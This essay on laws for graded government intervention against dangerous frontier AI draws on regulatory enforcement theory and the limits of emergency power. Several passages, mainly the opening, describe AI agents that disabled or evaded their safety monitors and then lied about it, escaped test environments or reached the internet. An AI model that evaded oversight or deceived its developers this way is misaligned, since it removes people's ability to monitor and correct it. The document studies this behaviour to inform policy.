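# Graded government intervention in dangerous AI development: weighing effectiveness against checks on power

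## What a graded intervention plan is and what it has to balance

A graded intervention plan sets out how a government may respond, in steps, to an artificial intelligence (AI) project that it believes to be dangerous. The first steps are mild, such as a demand for information, and the last may be a shutdown or a takeover. Most of these projects belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Aviation, workplace and environmental regulators have held powers of this kind for decades, but the law provides few such powers over AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system may run again.

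Such a plan would have to settle how officials respond when, for example, a frontier developer tells a government office that a model still in training has evaded its monitoring software. The model might have deleted a logging component and then denied it. Nobody outside the company has seen the evidence. Officials could ask for a fuller report, send in testers, have the company cut the model's internet access, stop the training run, or wait. For any order, they also have to decide what evidence is enough and on what day the order ends.

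The case is invented, but it is close to real events. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement) had weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). One of them removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Three months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face, which made the question of government powers urgent.

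California has a rule for the first half of the invented case. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, these include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. But as Perez points out, the statute does not specify what the office should do with the report, or ensure that it has the expertise and authority to step in.

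### Six measures, from mild to severe

The measures open to a government fall into six broad kinds.

| Measure | What it physically does | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Required reporting | Moves information from the company to a public office | The model, its training and its users |
| Inspection and testing | Gives outside experts access to the model and the company's records | Training and use, unless the findings lead to another order |
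| Limits on one capability or group of users | Blocks certain requests, tools or accounts | The rest of the service, and what the model is able to do |
| Suspension of deployment | Cuts customers off from the model | The stored model, the company's own use of it, and further training |
| Halt to training | Stops the computation that is making a model more capable | Finished models, and any saved copy of the unfinished one |
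| State custody of the model or company | Puts officials in control of the model's files, the machines or the firm | The model's dangerous abilities, copies held elsewhere, and rival projects |

Each kind covers a range of measures. For reporting, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps one day need approval in advance. For technical controls, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an AI agent or a whole company account.

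An order to "stop the system" is therefore too vague to carry out. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different firms often control them. An agent that loses one tool may try again with another, and shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to everyone else who uses it. Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo the messages it has already sent or the payments it has already made.

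### The parts of a rung

An escalation ladder is a set of measures ordered from mild to severe, with rules for moving up and down. A rung is one of these measures, along with who may order it and under what conditions. To write a usable rung, lawmakers have to specify the trigger, the decision-maker, the measure, its duration, the review, and the rules for moving back down.

The trigger is the fact or finding that permits a move to that rung. Small differences in its wording matter. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that define a control incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls an operator has set to define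 the task or ensure human oversight. A model that deletes its own monitor would probably meet that definition. It is less clear whether it would meet California's, because someone would also have to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

Perez compares several models from existing safety law for who decides on an intervention. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can act faster by issuing its own order where a lawsuit is impracticable, but that order is shorter, lasting at most sixty days.

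A fixed end date of this sort is a sunset clause, a rule that a power or order lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. It is one kind of check, meaning any rule or body that can limit, review, end or punish the use of a power. Another is judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official order is lawful, but a ruling against one order may not stop the government from issuing another like it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a district court issued an injunction against the suspension because it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department withdrew the order and issued a second one to the same effect, so the drillers still could not drill despite winning in court. An appeals court then held that the injunction had bound only the first order.

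Lawmakers can forget to plan how restrictions will be lifted, since nobody is thinking about that when an emergency begins. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it set no return date. It later specified the fixes each aircraft needed before flying again. Requiring proof of safety suits a fault that engineers can find and repair. It suits the monitoring case badly, because a developer that cannot explain why the model evaded its monitor may be unable to prove that the model will not do so again, and the order could last forever. An order with only an end date can lapse while the danger is still there. Perez would combine the two approaches. Each emergency order would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and it would state the conditions for resuming work and who may certify that the company has met them.

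### Ordering by severity and ordering by merit

A ladder orders measures by severity, meaning how much they take away from the company and its users. This differs from ranking them by merit, which depends on how much harm each measure prevents, what its drawbacks are, and how well others can check the officials who use it. The mildest measure is therefore not necessarily the safest place to start.

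In the monitoring case it probably isn't. A second report would come from the same company and might draw on the logs that the model had tampered with, and the training run would continue in the meantime. Outside testers would be more intrusive but would very likely learn more. Reporting is more useful earlier, before any emergency. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes California's law as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

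Severe measures can also fail to address the danger. Halting a training run is a more severe step than limiting what a finished model may do, but it does nothing about a dangerous model that is already finished. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) separates restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a finished model) for this reason. Once dangerous systems exist, the useful controls are mostly on inference. An abrupt stop can also cause harm. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a prescribed order because cutting the power at the wrong moment can release the gas that the shutdown was meant to contain. Shutting down an AI service that a hospital or power grid depends on might require similar care.

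Even the severity of an order is hard to judge from its text. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. On paper this limited only one group of users, but Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown, as Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts. Duration makes it even harder to rank interventions by severity, since a three-day halt to training may cost a company less than an indefinite ban on one popular feature.

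The least-intrusive-measure rule connects the two orderings. Under it, a severe measure is lawful only if no milder one would be enough. Officials can judge that in advance and skip a rung that plainly cannot contain the danger. If courts instead read the rule as a duty to try each lower rung first, officials could spend the critical days on measures they expected to fail. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, seems closer to letting officials judge in advance. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an order would have to fit the nature and urgency of the incident. Officials could begin with limits on access or computing power, but could presumably start with a more severe measure if the case were urgent enough.

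### Three ways to go wrong

A missed danger occurs when a government fails to intervene against a dangerous project or intervenes too late. A false alarm occurs when it intervenes in good faith against a project that is not dangerous. Both are errors about the facts. Abuse occurs when a government uses its power to intervene for a purpose other than the one it was given for, and this can happen even when the project is dangerous.

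It is hard to say how common each failure would be. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody had stopped the system. This doesn't establish that missed danger is the usual failure, because a database of AI harms would not include needless shutdowns of harmless systems. Many of the incidents also involved deepfakes, fraud or vehicles, which are very different from a training run.

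The harm from each kind of mistake is no easier to estimate. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, containing a dangerous model after training may be prohibitively difficult, and not training it would be far easier. If that is right, intervening late is much harder than intervening early, and officials should tolerate some false alarms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, fears the opposite error. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that a federal shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways", and that companies might meet the official standard and then stop competing on safety. These predictions favor different designs for a ladder of interventions, and a government has to choose one before it knows which prediction is closer to the truth.

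A graded intervention plan cannot guard against everything at once, because a safeguard against one error can make another more likely. As a check on abuse, Washington's transit authority once did not publicise the emergency buttons on its escalators, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

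Almost every part of a rung involves a trade-off between effectiveness and checks on power. If lawmakers lower the trigger, officials catch more real dangers but also gain more pretexts to intervene. Court approval in advance screens out weak or spiteful orders but takes time. A sunset clause limits abuse, but a justified order may lapse if a legislature or agency cannot agree on renewal. Harsh responses can also reduce the evidence available, because a developer that expects a halt each time it reports an incident has a reason to look less hard for incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, find such tensions across AI regulation; for instance, restricting a model's offensive capabilities may also degrade its useful ones.

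Independent testing reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, rather than trading one for the other, because it gives officials better evidence. However, it also gives more people access to a valuable and possibly dangerous model.

### Why neither side can decide alone

The case for leaving the decision to the developer is that the developer knows more and can act faster. When a model in an OpenAI training run reached the live internet in September 2026, the company's monitoring flagged the breach within fifteen minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. California gives a developer fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or twenty-four hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A public office that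 relies on such reports cannot be the first to respond. President Trump, advised by executives such as Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, has urged the industry to police itself.

The developer designs the tests, interprets the results and shapes what outsiders may examine, but its revenue and reputation depend on keeping the model running. It may also fall behind if it stops and its rivals carry on. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough without government intervention. Even an honest company could be wrong about its own model because, as Anthropic now concedes in its scaling policy, AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be able to obscure the evidence.

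Officials have different weaknesses. Regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate a frontier model, so they depend heavily on the developer's account. Officials may also act from improper motives. When the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic in 2026, a federal judge found that the attempt was likely unlawful retaliation for protected speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. When officials don't give reasons, the public cannot judge whether an order is sound, mistaken or improper. The government, for example, disclosed no specific national-security finding for its June order against Anthropic's models.

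The obvious remedy is to split the decision, as the AI Kill Switch Act attempts to do. The Department of Homeland Security would issue the order, and the company would carry it out on its own servers and confirm compliance. Federal officials could then verify the result through audits or on-site inspections, but in most cases they would still rely on the company for the first account of what the model had done.

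## Theories of step-by-step enforcement

A government agency that relies on a developer for information has good reason to keep the developer cooperative, but it also needs a way to compel it when cooperation fails. Regulators of mines, nursing homes and factories have long had the same problem. They and scholars argued over whether companies obey the law only under threat, or will mostly obey if an inspector explains what is wrong. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued that a regulator needs both methods. It should try persuasion first, turn to punishment if the firm takes advantage, and forgive the firm once it complies.

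### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base because it makes up most of the regulator's work. The steps above it are, in order, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspended licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up when the firm refuses to comply and back down when it complies.

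Regulators start with persuasion partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. Inspectors who routinely prosecute spend much of their time in court, and companies respond by looking for loopholes, which the government then closes with ever more specific rules. In industries where technology changes quickly, written rules fall behind, and officials have to rely on persuasion. Threats can also antagonise people who meant to obey. A taxpayer who has made an honest mistake will probably pay if the auditor assumes good faith, but may fight if the auditor calls him a cheat.

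For AI, the best reason to start gently may be that friendly inspectors learn more. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, and in almost every one, at least one staff member gave the inspectors a useful tip. Some informants acted from conscience, but others hoped that helping would spare them punishment, a motive that disappears if the regulator never punishes anyone.

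Persuasion alone fails with companies that exploit it. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5 percent was credible. A severe sanction can thus support milder measures even when officials rarely use it. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term "benign big gun" for a regulator that has such a sanction but rarely needs it.

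A regulator that has only a severe sanction may be unable to use it. If an agency's only power is to take a television station off the air, it cannot credibly threaten to do so over a minor breach, and the station knows this. Very harsh laws can therefore lead to weak enforcement. A range of sanctions gives officials a response the public will accept at each level of seriousness. It also discourages delay, since a firm that stalls in the hope of a better deal faces a larger penalty later.

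### When breaking the rule pays

A simple condition describes when a company that cares only about money will comply. Its gain from breaking the rule must be smaller than the probability of detection times the penalty:

gain < probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a frontier developer would save $2 million by skipping a required test of its monitoring software. If officials have a 25 percent chance of noticing and the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the developer runs the test. If the chance of detection falls to 15 percent, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, so the developer skips the test.

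The condition assumes that officials always impose the penalty. Suppose that their only power is a shutdown costing the developer $200 million, and that political pressure would let them use it in 2 percent of the cases they detect. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1 million, which is too little to deter. A $12 million fine that officials could impose in 80 percent of detected cases would bring the expected penalty to $2.4 million, which would be enough.

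Adding the fine also makes the shutdown more credible. A developer that ignores the fine can no longer hope to escape notice, and the public may accept a harsher response. If the chance of a shutdown then rises to 20 percent, ignoring the fine saves the developer $2 million but carries an expected loss of $40 million.

Real companies don't always calculate like this. Australia and several other countries sharply raised their penalties for cartels on the assumption that companies do. Parker and Nielsen (2011) question that assumption in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*. Financial penalties are also limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If an accident could do far more damage than that, the threat of a fine may deter too little.

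The condition covers one decision, but a regulator and a company usually deal with each other many times. The political scientist John Scholz modelled their relationship as a repeated game, and Ayres and Braithwaite built on his example of a factory that emits sulfur. The company can cooperate by cutting pollution in the most effective way, or evade the spirit of the rules. The regulator can be flexible about technical breaches or enforce every rule strictly.

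| Factory | Agency | Sulfur removed | Cost to the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Flexible | 100 tons | $2 million |
| Evades | Flexible | 50 tons | $1 million |
| Cooperates | Strict | 125 tons | $4 million |
| Evades | Strict | 75 tons | $3 million |

In a single encounter, the factory saves $1 million by evading, whether or not the agency is strict, and the agency removes 25 more tons by being strict, whether or not the factory evades. So the factory evades, the agency is strict, and 75 tons are removed at a cost of $3 million. Both would have done better by cooperating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

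If the agency and the factory deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can give the factory a reason to cooperate by using a strategy called tit for tat. The agency starts out flexible, becomes strict after the factory evades, and becomes flexible again after the factory cooperates. Evading then saves the factory $1 million in the first round. Compared with cooperating throughout, it costs the factory $1 million more in every later round if it keeps evading, or $2 million more in the next round if it goes back to cooperating. Leaving aside interest, the factory does better by cooperating if it thinks another round is more likely than not. Tit for tat gives it no reason to cooperate in the last round.

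So the theory works only if there is time for several rounds, regulators can tell cooperation from evasion, and both sides expect to meet again. Frontier AI seems to meet the last condition, since there are few leading developers and each releases new models often. But regulators have poor information, and a single round might include a training run that produces a system nobody can contain.

### Light first penalties among neighbours

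The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graded penalties in places with no regulator. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied people who share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system, where each person gains by taking more but everyone loses if all do so. She proposed eight design principles to explain why some sharing arrangements last. Under the fifth, graduated sanctions, other users or officials who answer to them penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

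A light first penalty shows offenders that somebody noticed, without driving them out of the group. It also allows for mistakes and bad luck. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) write in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* that graduated sanctions help hold a community together while still punishing serious cases.

The resource users Ostrom studied expect to live beside one another for years, and overuse normally causes damage slowly enough for a warning to help. They can also monitor one another easily. In one Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time, so anyone who takes water out of turn is easy to see. AI developers, by contrast, work in private. Rival companies might be good judges of each other's safety failures, but they would also profit from each other's shutdowns, so they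 could hardly be trusted to police one another without an independent check.

### Steps as signals between adversaries

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, studied step-by-step escalation between two sides with no shared community and no authority above them. His *On Escalation* (1965) sets out a ladder of 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to all-out nuclear war at the top. Thresholds, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, separate groups of rungs, and both sides would notice if either crossed one. With each move, a government signals how much it is willing to risk, while a worse step remains for the opponent to avoid.

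Ayres and Braithwaite also draw on nuclear strategy. They quote Thomas Schelling, another theorist of nuclear bargaining, who observed that an aggressor expecting no opposition may change his mind when he meets some. They also compare a regulator with only one drastic sanction to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces, and so has to overreact or give way.

Kahn's ladder requires enough time between moves for each side to interpret the last one and respond, and enough information to interpret it correctly, but it doesn't require the two sides to deal with each other again after the crisis. The opponent can also escalate. A company might respond to an order by suing, lobbying, or moving its work abroad, so officials should consider what each rung will provoke as well as what it will prevent.

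The comparison fails in one respect when the danger lies in the model. A warning to a developer may change what its managers do, but it does not affect a model that is already running until somebody at the company acts. Officials who treat an intermediate step as a signal therefore have to add the company's reaction time to their own.

### What the tests found

More people have recommended responsive regulation than have tested it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, observed that substantial evidence supported its separate ideas but that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They also distinguished a tit-for-tat version from one that draws on restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repairing harm. A test also has to examine responsive regulation itself and not just any form of escalation. Regulatory Frontlines'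 *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) points out that not every scheme that escalates, or even every use of tit for tat, is responsive regulation in Ayres and Braithwaite's sense.

Parker and Nielsen surveyed Australian businesses about the country's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC. Seeing the regulator as a threat somewhat changed how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair did better in both their attitudes to compliance and their management of it. This supports the theory's claim that toughness works best alongside fair treatment. But only a minority of businesses saw the ACCC as a responsive regulator, so the theory may be hard to put into practice. The study also measured perceptions, and firms that already take compliance seriously may be more inclined to think the regulator fair.

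An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, found a cluster that matched the benign big gun. These agencies had drastic powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over banks and the broadcasting tribunal's power to revoke licences, but almost never used them. The study shows that the pattern exists but not that it works because, as the authors acknowledge, it could not measure how well each agency achieved its goals. An agency may leave its powers unused because companies obey, or because it is too close to them to want to act.

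Researchers have tested Ostrom's principles more extensively. Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 separate cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles were present. In 36 cases, they had enough information to tell whether the community used graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities that did, 13 succeeded, compared with 4 of the 16 that did not. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.019), and the association was moderate, at about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the strongest.

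The review cannot show that graduated penalties caused the success. The cases come from published research rather than a random sample, and well-run communities may have adopted several good practices together. Work prompted by *Governing the Commons* has therefore also studied combinations of principles. *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016), for example, examined 69 irrigation, fishery and forestry cases to see which sets of principles lead to success. Cox and colleagues also did not compare graduated penalties with a single harsh one, since some of the communities without graduated penalties may have had no penalties at all.

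Monitoring had a much stronger association with success. Where the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 of 28 communities succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 where the monitors were neither. This fits the compliance condition, in which a penalty has little effect if nobody detects the breach. Penalties that are written down but not enforced don't help much either. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, all had graduated penalties in their rules, but only the successful one applied them strictly. If these results carry over to AI, governments should probably put more effort into finding out what developers are doing than into refining the steps of enforcement.

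### The objection from irreversible harm

A regulator that moves up an enforcement pyramid has to wait at each level to see how the firm responds. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argue that this may not be feasible when the risk is potentially catastrophic, and that the right response may be to go straight to the higher levels. Suppose officials try a warning, a fine and a partial restriction for a month each before ordering a halt, and each month carries a 5 percent chance of irreversible harm. The chance that the harm happens before the halt is about 14 percent.

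Tit for tat requires the regulator to accept one bad outcome and punish it to get better behaviour afterwards. This does not help with dangerous AI development, where the first failure may be the last.

Defenders of the pyramid can reply that starting at the bottom is only a presumption, which officials can set aside. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves said that deterrence would fail with irrational firms, and that regulators needed sanctions that remove the ability to do harm, such as revoking a licence. Baldwin and Black report that Braithwaite later proposed negotiation with virtuous firms, deterrence for rational ones and incapacitation for incompetent or irrational ones, though he still wanted regulators to open with negotiation.

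The reply is right that a ladder can start high. The trigger is still a problem, however, because the pyramid bases the response on how cooperative the firm is, and a cooperative firm can have a dangerous model. A developer whose model has evaded its monitoring might report at once, hand over every log and admit that it cannot explain what happened. Under the pyramid it would get the gentlest treatment, but the danger may require a halt. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Baldwin and Black cite, similarly complained that under ordinary regulation, firms that cause widespread harm can escape lightly by cooperating, while minor offenders suffer for being difficult.

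An AI enforcement ladder therefore probably needs two kinds of trigger. Officials would penalize a company for concealment, delay or refusal to cooperate. They would restrict a model on evidence of danger, however helpful the company had been, and present the restriction as a precaution rather than a punishment. A developer could then report bad news without risking a fine for it, although the restriction might still cost it money.

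### Other ways a ladder can fail

Baldwin and Black also drew on fifty interviews about enforcement by Defra, the UK environment department, and its partner bodies. One problem was the number of regulators, with the State Veterinary Service, the Rural Payments Agency and local authorities all responsible for identifying cattle, for instance. A firm facing several regulators may not know whose warning to take seriously, and warnings it doesn't understand won't deter it. American AI developers could face the same problem, since California's emergency office, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon have all taken some part in overseeing them or acting against them.

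Individual enforcement measures caused other problems. Fisheries officials would issue a written warning only if they had evidence that would stand up in court, which removed much of the advantage of a mild, quick measure. At the severe end, revoking a major utility's licence may be so disruptive that nobody believes the threat. An AI service that hospitals or power companies depend on could gain the same protection. Companies may also focus more on competitors than on regulators, and a developer that fears losing its lead might accept a fine as a cost of staying ahead.

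Baldwin and Black conclude that, besides a firm's compliance, a regulator should respond to the firm's attitudes and ways of working, the institutions around the regulator, the different logics of its tools, its own performance, and changes in all of these. This is sensible but demanding, and each added consideration gives officials more discretion and makes it harder for a court or the public to tell whether they have used that discretion properly.

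Discretion is already the weak point of the original theory. Repeated contact between regulators and companies builds trust, but it can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the study of 96 Australian agencies, regulators were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite note that this could indicate either healthy cooperation or capture. An office for frontier AI would oversee few companies and would probably hire from them.

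They would remedy this by giving a third party, such as a trade union or consumer group, access to all the regulator's information, a seat at negotiations and the right to take a company to court. They also insist on appeals to independent courts and a legal maximum for sanctions. A third party could help check both capture and abuse, but critics warn that such groups may turn into shadow regulators or cause deadlock. In AI, their access would also carry the same security risk as outside testing.

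### When steps should beat a single severe power

Stepwise escalation should work better than a single severe power where officials can tolerate one more breach. They can usually tolerate a late report, an incomplete test or a missing record, and most of a developer's dealings with a government are likely to involve matters of this kind. For escalation to work, officials also need to detect breaches quickly and deal with the same company again. Bank and reactor supervisors come close to meeting these conditions because they watch the same institutions year after year. AI officials would be in a weaker position even with frequent contact, since a company's good record with one model may be weak evidence of how its next one will behave.

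Officials must also be willing to use each rung. If a company could wait out the lower rungs, a single severe power that officials are willing to use would work better.

If the first failure could be irreversible, officials should start with a measure that can contain the danger by itself. Milder measures are still useful afterward. For example, officials could order a short halt, send in testers, and then replace the halt with narrower limits as the evidence improves. Baldwin and Black warn that it is hard to return to milder measures after a punishment, because punishment damages the trust they rely on. A halt might do less damage if officials explained from the start that it was a precaution, especially if they also told the company what evidence would end it.

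## Theories of how to limit emergency power

A halt that officials call a precaution can last for years if nobody has to justify renewing it. Legal scholars have long worried about this problem, and they debated it more urgently after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the US government detained hundreds of people on suspicion. Most of their proposals concern detention, where a mistake takes away an innocent person's freedom. A halted AI developer loses time and money, which a government can more easily compensate. But the danger that prompts a halt may be greater than any single attack and harder for outsiders to see.

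Much of the debate goes back to *Korematsu*, the 1944 Supreme Court case that upheld the military's expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes. Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He feared the ruling more than the expulsion, because a military order ends with the emergency, but a ruling that it was constitutional "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) describes a series of scholars who have tried to solve the problem Jackson left, of how a government can do what an emergency requires without making such measures normal.

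### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes letting the government act at once but making its emergency powers harder to keep as time passes. The executive could act alone for up to one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. If a vote fell short, the powers would lapse. In a shorter version for *The American Prospect*, Ackerman set the first extension at two months and required votes in both houses of Congress.

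Suppose Congress had adopted these rules for AI, and the president halted a training run on 1 March, while Congress was in session.

| Period | Approval required | Votes needed in a Senate of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 March | None beyond the president | 0 |
| 8 March to 7 May | Simple majority | 51 |
| 8 May to 7 July | 60 percent | 60 |
| 8 July to 7 September | 70 percent | 70 |
| From 8 September, two months at a time | 80 percent | 80 |

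A halt still in force on 1 September would have survived three votes. If 75 senators had supported it in March, 66 in May and 62 in July, it would have ended on 7 July, even though a majority still supported it.

Ackerman wants the minority to have this veto because a governing party can use an emergency to win elections, and because a president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Such a president also has a reason to hide embarrassing facts, so Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. Under these rules, a president could not easily keep a halt in place to punish a company that the opposition wanted to protect.

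Ackerman argues that carefully defining an emergency is not enough, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch the definition. An absolute time limit, however, is too rigid. Poland's constitution allows an emergency to last ninety days, with a single extension of sixty, and officials may be tempted to break the law if the danger outlasts that limit. Requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension lets an emergency continue while nearly everyone still recognises the danger. South Africa's constitution has a simple version of this rule, with a 60 percent vote for later extensions, but when Ackerman wrote, the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats and could have met that threshold alone.

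The trigger for emergency powers is the hardest part of Ackerman's proposal to apply to AI. He would allow an emergency only after a major attack. A warning of "clear and present danger" would not be enough, because security services always describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret. For AI, this rule would bar officials from using emergency powers until after the first catastrophe. A usable version would need an earlier trigger that outsiders can confirm, such as a model's escape from a test environment. This would give up some of the protection Ackerman wanted, because people can dispute the significance of an escape more easily than that of a destroyed building.

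### Objections to the emergency constitution

Tribe and Gudridge doubt that Ackerman's emergencies would be short or rare. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency rule, the country would spend a tenth of its time under it. Once politicians could declare a state of emergency, they would also feel pressure to do so after small attacks, because refusing might look like indifference to the victims.

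They also object that Ackerman leaves the powers themselves undefined. If the statute lists them in advance, the president may receive powers the crisis does not require and lack others that it does. If Congress chooses them after the crisis begins, it has to weigh security against liberty during a panic, when it is least able to. An escalation ladder eases this dilemma because lawmakers can define several measures in a calm period and leave officials only the choice among them.

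Another objection is that the dramatic powers may be the wrong ones. Preventing attacks depends mostly on continuous, routine work, such as translating and sharing intelligence. Tribe and Gudridge call the emergency constitution "broad where it needs to be narrow". With AI, too, permanent access for inspectors might prevent more harm than a power to halt everything for a few months.

Tribe and Gudridge suggest that Ackerman's rising majorities could even backfire, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group decisions. Repeated debate and supermajority rules, on this view, may push like-minded people towards extremes. Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replies that Sunstein's evidence comes from juries, whose members are novices, unlike politicians, who hear competing arguments every day. He adds that if supermajority rules inflamed opinion, the two-thirds vote needed to override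 a president's veto would be suspect too. Ackerman's argument seems stronger, though neither side offers evidence from votes on emergencies.

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects that Congress usually rallies behind the president in a crisis. Ackerman agrees that it will do so at first, but relies on the automatic lapse of emergency powers to limit the president later. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but the emergency continues if Congress ignores this requirement. Under Ackerman's plan, inaction would end the emergency, so the president would have to ask Congress for a vote to extend it.

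Cole also points out that different powers may need different time limits. Ackerman prefers a single vote on the whole package, so that the public can see who is responsible for continuing it. Cole's point is probably stronger for AI, because a single vote might force Congress either to keep a halt to training that is no longer necessary or to lose a limit on access that is still needed.

The two sides disagree most about courts. Ackerman would suspend part of ordinary constitutional law during the emergency. Tribe and Gudridge answer that judges need that law to decide hard cases. Ackerman bans torture absolutely, for instance, but a judge who has to decide whether sleep deprivation counts as torture needs some account of why torture is wrong. An AI statute would do better to leave ordinary rights in force. The judge who found that the Pentagon had probably retaliated against Anthropic relied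 on the ordinary protection of speech, which a list of emergency rights might not have included.

Ackerman concedes that Congress might write a bad emergency statute, or pass a good one and then repeal or bypass it during a panic. In the United States, his rules would be an ordinary law because a constitutional amendment is not feasible, so a later Congress could change them by simple majority.

### Breaking the law openly

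Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, asks whether a government's response to a violent crisis must always be constitutional. He thinks officials may sometimes have to break the law to protect the public, but that they should admit it and ask the public to ratify what they did. If the public refuses, the officials may face lawsuits or prosecution. Gross deliberately puts approval after the act, so that officials, who cannot know whether it will come, must believe the danger is serious enough to justify the personal risk. Because no court has to declare the act lawful, it also sets no precedent of the kind Jackson feared. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) distinguishes this approach from political realism, which also accepts action outside the law.

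Ackerman thinks this is a dangerous gamble. Once officials treat breaking the law as a virtue, they may stir up fear to keep their powers, and a frightened public is also more likely to ratify what they have done. Gross's best reply is that officials break the law in emergencies anyway. If they do it secretly or justify it with a strained legal opinion, the public never gets to judge them, and the next government can use the same opinion.

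An AI developer would have no duty to obey an openly unlawful order, and officials often need the company's engineers to find every copy of a model and shut it down safely. Gross's approach therefore suits measures that officials can carry out themselves, such as cutting the power to a building. It may be useful as a last resort for dangers that legislators did not foresee, but a government that can already foresee the danger has time to pass a law.

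### Trusting the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American legal scholars, argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it can act faster and keep secrets better. Judges who second-guess the executive, they argue, may cause delay without knowing enough to improve the decision. They also doubt one of the main reasons given for special safeguards, which is that fear makes governments systematically overreact.

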